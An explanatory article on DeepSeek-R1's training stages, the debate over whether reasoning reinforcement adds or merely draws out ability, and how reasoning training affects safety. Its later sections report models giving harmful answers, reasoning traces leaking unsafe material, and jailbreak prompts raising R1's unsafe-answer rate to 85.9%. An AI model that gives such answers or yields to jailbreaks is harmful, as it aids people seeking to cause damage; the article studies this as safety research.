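According to DeepSeek's paper, the second round of fine-tuning started from DeepSeek-V3-Base. The introduction says that the company retrained this base model on the new data, and the appendix on training settings lists it as the starting point for both rounds. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025), a study of R1's reasoning by researchers at Mila and McGill University in Montreal, reads the paper the same way and stresses that this stage "starts anew". The researchers had no inside information, so their agreement supports this reading of the paper but is not independent evidence of how DeepSeek trained the model.

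The lineage is then as follows:

| Model | Started from | Trained on |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Base model | Reasoning reinforcement |
| Dev1 | Base model | A few thousand traces, rewritten from R1-Zero's |
| Dev2 | Dev1 | Reasoning reinforcement |
| Dev3 | Base model | About 600,000 reasoning examples, mostly correct solutions written by Dev2, and 200,000 others |
| R1 | Dev3 | Reinforcement learning with mixed rewards |

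Dev3 was trained from the same base model as Dev2, not from Dev2 itself, so the difference between their scores compares two ways of training that model rather than measuring what fine-tuning added to Dev2. Dev3 scored 4.1 points higher on AIME, which means that imitating a very large number of selected solutions worked slightly better than a little imitation followed by reinforcement learning. This is less surprising given that DeepSeek discarded Dev2's wrong answers before training Dev3 on the rest. Dev3 also trained on additional problems that a rule couldn't check, for which DeepSeek-V3 compared the solutions with reference answers.

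The same caution applies to the drop on AIME from 77.9 for R1-Zero to 59.0 for Dev1, which DeepSeek attributes to the small size of the first fine-tuning set. Dev1 was trained from the base model, not from R1-Zero, so no model lost ability by learning to write readably. The base model scored 15.6 at the start of R1-Zero's training, and fine-tuning on a few thousand examples raised that to 59.0. This was a much larger gain than the 15 points that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks added afterwards, though the starting score was low partly because base models handle unfamiliar prompts poorly.

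The fine-tuning examples came from R1-Zero, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, so it would be wrong to conclude that fine-tuning matters more than reinforcement learning. The first two rounds of reinforcement learning for reasoning, in R1-Zero and Dev2, affected R1 only through the text those models wrote. The third, at the start of the last stage, trained R1 directly.

Fine-tuning on text can evidently transfer much of a model's reasoning ability. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller base model from Alibaba, on the same 800,000 samples and got 72.6 on AIME, compared with 47.0 when it applied over 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning for reasoning to a model of the same size. Other effects of reinforcement learning may not transfer as well. If Dev2 had picked up a bad habit on requests unrelated to mathematics, filtered solutions to mathematics problems would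 be unlikely to pass it on. A side effect found in R1-Zero, such as a change in how it responds to dangerous requests, may therefore not exist in R1.

### The base model and R1-Zero

In DeepSeek's data, the comparison between the base model and R1-Zero best isolates the effect of reinforcement learning for reasoning, because R1-Zero is the base model with only that training added.

| | Base model | R1-Zero |
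|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 87.1 | 88.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions of the same kind) | 64.4 | 68.9 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 89.0 | 89.1 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 20.1 | 30.3 |
| CLUEWSC (Chinese pronoun puzzles) | 82.7 | 93.1 |
| IF-Eval (instructions about format) | 58.6 | 46.6 |

Knowledge and comprehension stayed level or improved, while the ability to follow format instructions, such as word limits, fell by 12 points. R1-Zero's reward did not depend on following such instructions, so the drop looks like a result of training on a narrow reward. The exact size of each difference is uncertain because base models are sensitive to prompt wording.

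R1's additional stages made it far better at following instructions and at giving answers a judge prefers, but R1-Zero still beats it on some benchmarks. R1-Zero scored 88.1 on the 2024 Chinese high school mathematics olympiad, compared with 78.8 for R1, and 75.8 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 71.5 for R1. The two models were trained differently from the base model onward, so the gap can't be attributed to preference training in particular. The language reward, the rewritten traces and the different amounts of reinforcement learning are all possible causes.

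### R1 and DeepSeek-V3

R1's sibling DeepSeek-V3 offers another comparison. DeepSeek made both from the same base model, and V3 answers without a long reasoning trace.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating | 1134 | 2029 |
| LiveCodeBench | 36.2 | 65.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1 | 71.5 |
| FRAMES (questions on long documents) | 73.3 | 82.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | 42.0 | 49.2 |
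| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 70.0 | 87.6 |
| IF-Eval | 86.1 | 83.3 |

R1's lead is largest in competition mathematics and programming, where its verifiable rewards were concentrated. Its lead is modest on real software bugs, where DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also compared the two models by school subject and found the biggest gains in science and mathematics. To DeepSeek's surprise, R1 also did better in the humanities and social sciences, perhaps because a longer trace helps the model understand the question.

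V3 keeps a small lead over R1 in following instructions about format, scoring 2.8 points higher on IF-Eval. DeepSeek concludes that the two models had different priorities, but the gap amounts to only about 15 of the benchmark's roughly 540 prompts and could easily be chance. Still, the comparison counts against the idea that long reasoning automatically makes a model better at following instructions.

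The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 partly on solutions written by early models of the R1 series, so V3 can't be treated as R1 without the reasoning training. To measure the benefit, DeepSeek tried the same data on an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5. Its score rose from 74.6 to 83.2 on MATH-500 and from 31.1 to 37.4 on LiveCodeBench, and its answers to the mathematics problems became about twice as long.

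R1's influence on V3 probably raised V3's reasoning scores, so the gap between the two models understates the effect of reasoning training on those tests. V3 also generated or graded much of R1's training data, including the preference pairs. And V3 had its own preference training, in which it voted on the quality of answers according to written principles. Comparing V3 with R1 therefore means comparing two complete training processes that share some components.

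### An experiment that would separate the rewards

An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system to find out what that part contributes. For R1's last stage, the natural design has four versions, all starting from Dev3:

| | Without preference rewards | With preference rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning rewards | Dev3, with no further training | Preference training only |
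| With reasoning rewards | Reasoning reinforcement only | R1 |

DeepSeek has published scores for two of the four, Dev3 and R1, which differ in both respects at once. With all four, the effect of the preference rewards could be measured twice, once with reasoning rewards present and once without:

$$\text{effect with reasoning rewards}=S_{\text{both}}-S_{\text{reasoning}}$$

$$\text{effect without them}=S_{\text{preference}}-S_{\text{Dev3}}$$

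Here $S$ is a model's score on some benchmark. If the preference rewards added 24 points on AlpacaEval with the reasoning rewards and 15 without them, the reasoning rewards would have made preference training more effective, and no single number could describe either reward's contribution.

A fair test would hold the number of training steps on each kind of prompt constant, so that a version doesn't do better merely because it trained for longer. It would repeat each run, since random variation can move a score on 30 questions by several points. It would also include safety tests and a judge whose instructions weren't used in training. Splitting the preference rewards into helpfulness and safety would give eight versions, six of them new.

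DeepSeek puts the cost of all of R1's reinforcement learning at $82,000, so six extra runs of the last stage alone would cost less than $500,000, not counting repeats. Cost is therefore not a convincing reason to skip them. Saving and testing the model at step 1,300 would be cheaper.

The earlier reasoning stage needs a different experiment because it influenced R1 through its training data. DeepSeek could fine-tune the base model on correct solutions from Dev1 instead of the same number from Dev2, keep everything else the same, and compare the results. Fine-tuning Dev2 itself on the 800,000 samples would show whether going back to the base model made a difference.

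Outsiders can do some of this with Olmo 3. Wang and colleagues report that the Allen Institute for AI released the data and the checkpoint from every training stage. After pretraining, the reasoning version went through supervised fine-tuning on traces, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Anyone can run the same safety test before and after each stage, which is impossible with R1's checkpoints.

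Olmo 3 uses preference pairs before verifiable rewards, a different order from R1's, so its results may not carry over to R1. A researcher would also have to check the public data to see what the preference pairs favoured before calling the DPO stage alignment, because DPO can learn from pairs chosen for correct reasoning as readily as from pairs chosen for tone or safety.

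## Whether reasoning reinforcement adds ability or draws it out

R1-Zero's average single-attempt accuracy on AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. This rise doesn't by itself show that the model gained new ability, because a model that fails on one attempt may succeed on another. If the base model could already reach most of the answers given enough tries, reinforcement learning may have only made its good attempts more common, without teaching it any new mathematics. On this view, the training draws out, or elicits, an ability that was already there.

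DeepSeek itself partly shares this view. Its paper says that pretrained checkpoints hold "substantial potential" for complex reasoning and presents reinforcement learning as a way to unlock it. The base model's pretraining text also fits this view, since it included written reasoning and OpenAI answers that gave the model worked solutions to learn from before R1-Zero's training began.

### Counting successes over many tries

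Researchers study the question with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that is right 5% of the time has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>64</sup>) of being right at least once in 64 tries.

| Chance of success on each try | pass@1 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
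| 0.1% | 0.1% | 6% | 23% |
| 1% | 1% | 47% | 92% |
| 5% | 5% | 96% | almost 100% |
| 60% | 60% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The ranking of two models can reverse as k, the number of tries per problem, grows. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time, and its reinforced version solves eight of them 60% of the time and the other two never. With one try per problem, the base model solves 5% of the problems on average and the reinforced model 48%. With 64 tries, the base model solves about 96% and the reinforced model about 80%.

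In practice, researchers draw a larger number of samples, $n$, count the correct ones, $c$, and calculate what share of all possible sets of k samples would include a correct answer:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

### The evidence for elicitation

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reasoning reinforcement on mathematics, programming and problems with images. Most of the models had 7 to 32 billion parameters and came from the Qwen2.5 family, with one from Llama 3.1. The reinforced models did better with one try per problem, but the original models usually caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its reinforced version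 at 128 tries.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on some of the olympiad-level problems in Omni-MATH, and tested it on others during training.

| Qwen2.5-7B (% solved) | Omni-MATH test, 1 try | Omni-MATH test, 256 tries | MATH-500, 1 try | MATH-500, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
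| 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Single-try accuracy on the harder test nearly tripled, while pass@256 fell by five points. Most of the gain came in the first 150 training steps, and most of the loss came later. Yue and colleagues write that base models do better with many tries on every benchmark, but their own figures include exceptions. On MATH-500, all six reinforcement learning algorithms they compared slightly beat the base model at 256 tries.

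The original and reinforced models solved mostly the same problems. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its reinforced version solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the reinforced model solved 20, and the original model solved all but one of those.

Luck could explain some of the base model's successes. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit it at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems. They found valid reasoning for five of six problems the base model had solved (excluding one unclear case) and for four of six the reinforced model had solved. The programming results are also hard to attribute to luck, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

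Yue and colleagues note that DeepSeek reported a similar trend before R1, for one model on two mathematics benchmarks, in the 2024 DeepSeekMath paper that introduced GRPO.

### Why pass@k can fall while a model learns

A lower pass@256 doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing new, because it combines gains on some problems with losses on others. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary training makes such losses likely. If one of eight samples is correct, the model's success rate on that question is probably around 1/8, and its pass@256 is already almost 100%. Further training on the question can barely raise that figure, but it keeps narrowing the range of solutions the model tries, so the model can lose rare successes on other questions.

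In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained for 20 passes over about 7,500 problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, its average single-try accuracy on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256, the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 tries, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number.

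Chen and colleagues then trained only on questions the model had just failed in all eight attempts, which give standard GRPO no training signal. Their version gives each wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the group's average, so it pushes the model away from those answers. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. A refined version of the method raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is three more questions out of 30, but left it almost unchanged on the two hard benchmarks above.

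"Unsolvable" here means only that 256 tries failed. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has a 77% chance of failing all 256, so the base model may already have been able to solve some of the problems that seemed to become solvable. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) likewise calls large-k pass rates a natural but imperfect stand-in for what a base model can do.

### Experiments with known pretraining

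Outside researchers cannot easily tell whether an ability is new when only the developer knows what data a model was pretrained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pretraining small models of 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then trained the models with GRPO on problems of various lengths and counted an answer as correct only if every step was correct.

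On problems of 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised single-try accuracy but never pass@128. On longer problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42% when training used problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally. The gains vanished when the training problems were much easier or much harder. Zhang, Neubig and Yue conclude that the two sides of the dispute have been testing different things, because benchmarks of ordinary mathematics and code test material that pretraining already covered well, while the studies that found new abilities mostly used unfamiliar tasks.

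In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) watched a model develop a new method. They pretrained it on an artificial language in which one symbol can replace a certain string of symbols, such as *b* for *dff*, then rewarded it only for reducing a long string to the right final symbol. The hard problems needed more single replacements than fit within the model's 256-token limit. Even with 1,024 tries, the pretrained model solved 17.5% of the test problems and none of the two hardest kinds. After reinforcement learning, it reliably solved these hard problems within 16 tries.

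After GRPO training, the model merged several replacements into one step, a shortcut that its pretraining data never contained. Because the researchers knew every rule of the language, they could check that the shortcuts were valid. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts also produced shortcuts, but most of these were invalid. That method copies everything in a successful attempt, including mistakes, while GRPO also penalises steps common in failed attempts.

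The shortcuts were new, but with more tokens, the pretrained model might have solved some of the problems one replacement at a time. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in an ordinary language model, Qwen3-4B, which learned to simplify logic circuits in ways it had rarely managed in 1,024 tries.

Another way past the limit is to train the model on a teacher's solutions. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, alternated reinforcement learning with brief fine-tuning of this kind. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems at the edge of what the model could solve in 256 tries. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. Since the teacher supplied solutions the model hadn't found, the result is weak evidence about what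 reinforcement learning can discover by itself.

### Longer training and models that already reason

Yue and colleagues trained for only 450 steps, compared with R1-Zero's 10,400. ProRL (2025), a project on prolonged reinforcement learning, claimed that longer training lets a model solve some problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, tested the successor to that model, ProRL v2, along with 19 other released models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Yang compared each with the model it started from, using eight tries per problem, and divided the change in single-try accuracy into three parts:

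- finishing, which means giving an answer before the token limit;
- reliability, which means being right more often among finished answers;
- reach, which means solving problems that the starting model had finished and got wrong all eight times, minus the reverse.

On physics problems, the average gain was 4.6 points at the token limit each model had trained with. Reliability accounted for 2.6 of these points, finishing for 1.7 and reach for 0.3. Reach accounted for at most 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also sampled more answers or read the solutions for 144 physics problems that only the reinforced model had solved, and found that only five showed real differences in physics.

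ProRL v2 accounted for two of those five, which slightly supports its developers' claim, but training length didn't predict reach across the models. The result also depends on Yang's definition of reach, which excludes problems the starting model never answered correctly if it ran out of tokens on some tries. Counting those problems would raise ProRL v2's reach to 6.7 points but leave the other models at about 2 or below.

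All 20 models started from models that already produced long reasoning traces, so Yang's results are a better guide to the last stage of R1's training, which began from Dev3, than to R1-Zero, which began from a base model.

Two other papers started from less-trained models. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 school-level problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 tries. The paper concludes that short training mainly teaches formatting and longer training adds a modest gain in reasoning. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints saved partway through pretraining, and found that both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. But 32 tries may be too few to show whether training added ability, since Yue and colleagues' base models often needed more than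 that to catch up with the trained ones.

These results suggest that ordinary reasoning reinforcement on familiar mathematics mostly makes existing solutions more reliable, but that reinforcement can produce new ones when the training problems are just beyond the model's ability. None of these experiments tested how R1-Zero's own gain divides between the two, so the split is unknown.

### Random and wrong rewards

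If training mostly draws out existing habits, even a poor reward might be enough. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the usual reward for correct answers with steadily worse rewards. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
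| Matching the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Matching a wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| Nothing: half of all responses, chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have another source. Shao and colleagues trace it to GRPO's clip, which affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. Suppose a token has a probability of 90% and the clip's limits are 0.8 and 1.2 times that value. The probability can't rise above 100%, or 1.11 times its old value, so the upper limit never stops an upward push. The lower limit does stop downward pushes once the probability falls below 72%. Random rewards push equally in both directions on average, but the clip cancels more of the downward pushes on likely tokens, so the model does more of what it already tended to do.

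Training with a random reward made Qwen2.5-Math-7B more likely to write its solutions as Python code, which the model could not run. Shao and colleagues found such code in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. If those two rates had stayed the same, using code in every answer would have raised the score by only about 11 points, less than the actual gain, so the random reward must have strengthened other useful habits too.

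Another possible explanation is that Qwen models had already seen the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the random-reward and inverted-reward experiments in a study of contaminated test data. Shao and colleagues' results give this explanation some support. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Memorised answers would produce this pattern, although two sets of 30 questions can also differ by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports no overlap between its training questions and the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math's data, and finds that random rewards with clipping mainly change how varied the model's outputs are.

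Unlike Qwen models, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models gained little from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse, while correct rewards still helped. The Qwen result therefore doesn't show that correct rewards are unnecessary, or that R1-Zero would have improved with random ones. It does weaken a lot of published research on this kind of training, because those studies usually used Qwen models. *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new methods on several model families and including a control run with meaningless rewards. Running that control on DeepSeek-V3-Base would show how much of R1-Zero's gain depended on rewarding correct answers.

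### Evidence from inside the models

Outputs can show that a base model sometimes reaches an answer, but not whether it gets there in the same way as the reinforced model. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked at activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They sorted the sentences in reasoning traces into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result. For each kind, they found a vector (a fixed list of numbers) that, when added to the base model's activations, makes it take that kind of step.

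They then built a hybrid in which the base model writes the answer while the reasoning model processes the same text. Where the two models predict different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determine which vector to add to the base model's activations. The base model's weights don't change. If the hybrid performs nearly as well as the reasoning model, the base model could already carry out the reasoning steps and mainly lacked the ability to select when to use them.

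The hybrids recovered about 76% of the gain on average for four models trained from the base by reinforcement learning alone, while adding a vector at only 5–12% of tokens. They recovered about 11% for four models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Using random vectors or vectors of the wrong kind removed most or all of the benefit.

Recovery was lower on harder problems than the 76% average. On two sets of competition-style mathematics, the hybrids for the two larger reinforced models recovered between 49% and 60% of the gain. In the largest, with 32 billion parameters, reinforcement learning had raised MATH-500 accuracy from 61% to 96%, and the hybrid reached 82%. The hybrid also depends on the reasoning model at every disagreement, so the timing it borrows may include a good deal of skill. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that low recovery in the distilled models could reflect the limits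 of their vectors as well as new kinds of reasoning step.

R1-Zero's training resembles that of the reinforced models, so these results suggest that much of what it learned was when to use steps the base model could already perform. Alibaba's QwQ-32B was the only model in the study that, like R1, combined supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. It behaved more like the distilled models, with a recovery of about 20%.

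Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. They found a direction in the activations of the base model Llama-3.1-8B that causes backtracking when added to the version distilled from R1, but not when added to the base model itself. The direction already existed in the base model and training gave it a new use, so neither "added" nor "drawn out" describes the change very well.

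Training can also achieve a lot with a small change to the weights. Venhoff and colleagues cite a second 2025 paper by Ward and others, in which rank-1 adapters recovered 73–90% of reasoning performance. A rank-1 adapter changes a whole table of weights using two lists of numbers, so a 5,000 by 5,000 table requires learning 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. Such a small change seems unlikely to hold much new mathematics, which suggests that most of the necessary knowledge was already in the base model. But a small change in the right place can greatly alter what a model does, so the size of a change is only a rough guide to its importance.

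### What the dispute changes

The dispute affects whether reasoning reinforcement counts as capability training. Alignment concerns how a model uses the abilities it already has, so one could argue that training is a kind of alignment if it only makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach.

This argument applies to some of the gain. A model that can solve a problem but puts the answer in the wrong format, or keeps writing until it runs out of tokens, has a bad output habit that a better prompt or a higher token limit may fix. The argument applies poorly to a model that is right once in 20 tries and can't identify the correct attempt, because prompting it to try harder won't make it reliable. Capability also includes how well a system performs a task, so a rise in accuracy from 5% to 60% is a gain in capability even if no new problem became solvable.

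Most users see one answer and can't check 256 of them. Reliability matters even more in long tasks, where errors accumulate. If a task has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it, raising a model's accuracy on each step from 95% to 99% raises its completion rate from 36% to 82%.

The same holds for dangerous tasks. Someone who wants help with a weapon and can't recognise a correct answer gets little help from a model that is right once in 256 tries, and much more from one that is usually right. When answers are easy to check, as with a program that either breaks into a system or doesn't, an attacker can keep sampling until one works, so the base model may already be dangerous. A safety evaluation that gives a model one try at such a task can therefore greatly underestimate the risk.

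## What reasoning training does to safety

A model that gets better at dangerous tasks is a greater risk only if people can get it to help with them. Training on mathematics and code can change how often the model helps with harmful requests, even though the reward doesn't score its responses to them.

### DeepSeek's tests of V3 and R1

DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of risk and translated them into English, which made 1,120 in all. GPT-4o labelled each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and in a sample its labels agreed with people's more than 95% of the time. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these results for the two models without the external filter:

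| Unsafe answers (%) | DeepSeek-V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 20.3 | 19.7 |
| Illegal activity | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| Harm to people | 17.5 | 32.5 |
| Ethics | 13.1 | 16.9 |
| All questions | 17.6 | 25.2 |

Nearly all of the increase came from questions about illegal activity and harm to people. Refusals fell from 8.1% to 5.6%. DeepSeek would rather the model engage with a question and warn about its risks than refuse, and answers of that kind fell by more percentage points, from 74.3% to 69.2%.

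DeepSeek writes that R1 performs "exceptionally well" on questions about illegal behaviour, but its own table contradicts this for the model without the external filter. R1 gave unsafe answers to 28.9% of these questions, the highest rate among the models DeepSeek compared, while GPT-4o's rate was 22.5%. DeepSeek may have been referring to its online service, where the filter cut R1's rate to 6.6%.

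The two models differ more on HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests where a higher score means safer behaviour. Without the filter, V3 scored 67.0. R1 scored 58.0 for its answers alone and 35.0 with the reasoning trace included. The trace, which anyone who runs the open weights can read, therefore often contained unsafe material even when the answer didn't.

DeepSeek attributes R1's low HarmBench score to questions about intellectual property. For example, R1 supplies the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World" on request, which the benchmark counts as unsafe. This makes the score less alarming, but it explains the gap with V3 only if V3 refuses such requests more often. DeepSeek gives no breakdown that would show whether it does. On the other five public benchmarks, R1 and V3 scored within about two points of each other.

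Jailbreak prompts widened the gap between V3 and R1. They raised V3's rate of unsafe answers from 17.6% to 36.4% and R1's from 25.2% to 85.9%, so R1's safeguards were evidently much easier to bypass.

R1 is nearly as safe as V3 when tested across a wider range of languages. DeepSeek translated its questions into 50 languages and gave five points for a safe answer, four for a refusal and none for an unsafe answer. V3 earned 75.3% of the possible points and R1 74.2%. By the same scoring, the Chinese and English results come to about 81% for V3 and 74% for R1. The gap is smaller in the wider set because V3 scored lower there, while R1 scored about the same. This may be because V3's safety training worked best in Chinese and English.

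Comparing V3 with R1 doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning for reasoning, because the two models differ in all their training after the base model. R1 could be less safe because of its reasoning training, or because it received less safety training than V3.

### The safety tax

Testing one model before and after each step is more informative. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on reasoning traces. Huang's team asked each version 1,000 harmful questions from the BeaverTails dataset and had a moderation model judge the answers. They also measured average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks.

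| | Harmful answers (%) | Reasoning accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.8 |
| After reasoning training | 60.4 | 63.4 |
| After further training on DirectRefusal | 0.8 | 32.5 |
| After further training on SafeChain instead | 30.8 | 56.3 |

DirectRefusal and SafeChain are two sets of example refusals. Every trace in DirectRefusal is the single sentence "I should not answer this question!", while the traces in SafeChain are long and contain step-by-step reasoning about why to refuse.

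Huang and colleagues call the loss of accuracy a safety tax. DirectRefusal left the model less accurate than it had been before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only seven points but left almost a third of the answers harmful. The contrast suggests the form of the examples matters. A model trained repeatedly on one-sentence traces may learn to reason less on every task, including mathematics.

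The model learned to reason by imitating reasoning traces and to refuse by imitating refusals, so neither step used reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning might give different results for safety training. The same caution applies to the reasoning step. We therefore can't conclude from their figures that reinforcement learning for reasoning made R1 less safe, or that R1's safety reward reduced its accuracy.

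These results are more relevant to DeepSeek's smaller distilled models, which also learned to reason by imitation. The 32-billion-parameter distilled model gave harmful answers to 50.7% of the questions. DirectRefusal cut this to 6.3% but lowered accuracy on the GPQA science questions from 55.6% to 40.4%. Huang and colleagues compare the 50.7% with 16.7% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. But DeepSeek started from the base version of that model, which had not been through the same safety training, so the comparison probably overstates the damage from distillation.

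A third reasoning model, LIMO-32B, gave harmful answers to only 29.5% of the questions. Safety training with SafeChain didn't reduce that rate, but it lowered GPQA accuracy by eight points.

The harmful rates also include some mild cases. One question asks what "the f word" is in Spanish, and the moderation model classifies a correct answer as harmful.

### Verifiable rewards and harmful requests

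In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen2.5 models before and after training to see whether reinforcement learning does the same damage. Six were trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for mathematics or code, and two, including s1.1-32B, by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces. Each model answered about 1,400 harmful prompts from five datasets. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by nearly 25 points after supervised fine-tuning.

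Cho and colleagues conclude that verifiable rewards preserve safety. The average supports this, but it hides large differences between models, as the results on BeaverTails, the largest of the five datasets, show:

| Starting model | Training | Harmful before (%) | Harmful after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement on mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement on mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6 | 38.0 |
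| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement on mathematics | 26.1 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement on code | 14.3 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement on mathematics | 14.3 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement on mathematics | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning (OpenThinker) | 9.9 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning (s1.1) | 9.9 | 50.3 |

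The improvement came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was not very safe to begin with. The "Instruct" models, which Alibaba had already trained to behave as assistants, all gave more harmful answers after reinforcement learning. The increase could be due to chance for the two smaller models, but the 32-billion-parameter model's rise of nearly six points is too large for that. Its results on the other four datasets hardly changed.

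Reinforcement learning also improved this model's reasoning much less. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 81.6% to 82.2%, and it solved one more of the 30 AIME problems. The s1.1 version reached 91.6% on MATH-500 and solved 12 more AIME problems. Training may have little effect on safety when it changes a model too little to improve its reasoning much.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B count against this explanation. Reinforcement learning raised its MATH-500 score from 64.6% to 78.2%, while its rate of harmful answers on BeaverTails rose by only two percentage points. But Qwen2.5-7B is a base model, like the one R1-Zero started from. The results are therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning on mathematics need not make a base model much more likely to give harmful answers, but weaker evidence that safety training survives it.

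### The safety-drift bound

Cho and colleagues also give a mathematical argument, in which each response to a prompt follows one of many possible paths. Path $r$ has a probability $g(r)$ of earning the reward and $s(r)$ of being safe. Suppose training fully maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the drift from the original model. Then, as in the derivation of DPO, each path's new probability is its old one multiplied by a weight, $w(r)=e^{g(r)/\beta}$, and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

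The new average safety is therefore $\mathbb{E}[sw]/\mathbb{E}[w]$, with both averages taken over the original model's paths. Subtracting the old average gives the change:

$$\text{change in safety}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[sw]}{\mathbb{E}[w]}-\mathbb{E}[s]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

The covariance, $\operatorname{Cov}(s,w)$, is positive if successful paths tend to be safer than others, negative if they tend to be less safe, and zero if success and safety are independent. Cho and colleagues present the formula as an upper limit on the change, but their proof shows that it equals the change.

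Suppose half of a model's paths succeed, half of them are safe, and $\beta$ is 0.5. A successful path has a weight of $e^2$, or 7.4, and a failing path has a weight of 1. After training, successful paths account for 7.4/8.4, or 88%, of responses.

| | Successful paths that are safe | Failing paths that are safe | Safety before | Safety after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success and safety independent | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
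| Success linked to unsafe behaviour | 20% | 80% | 50% | 27% |

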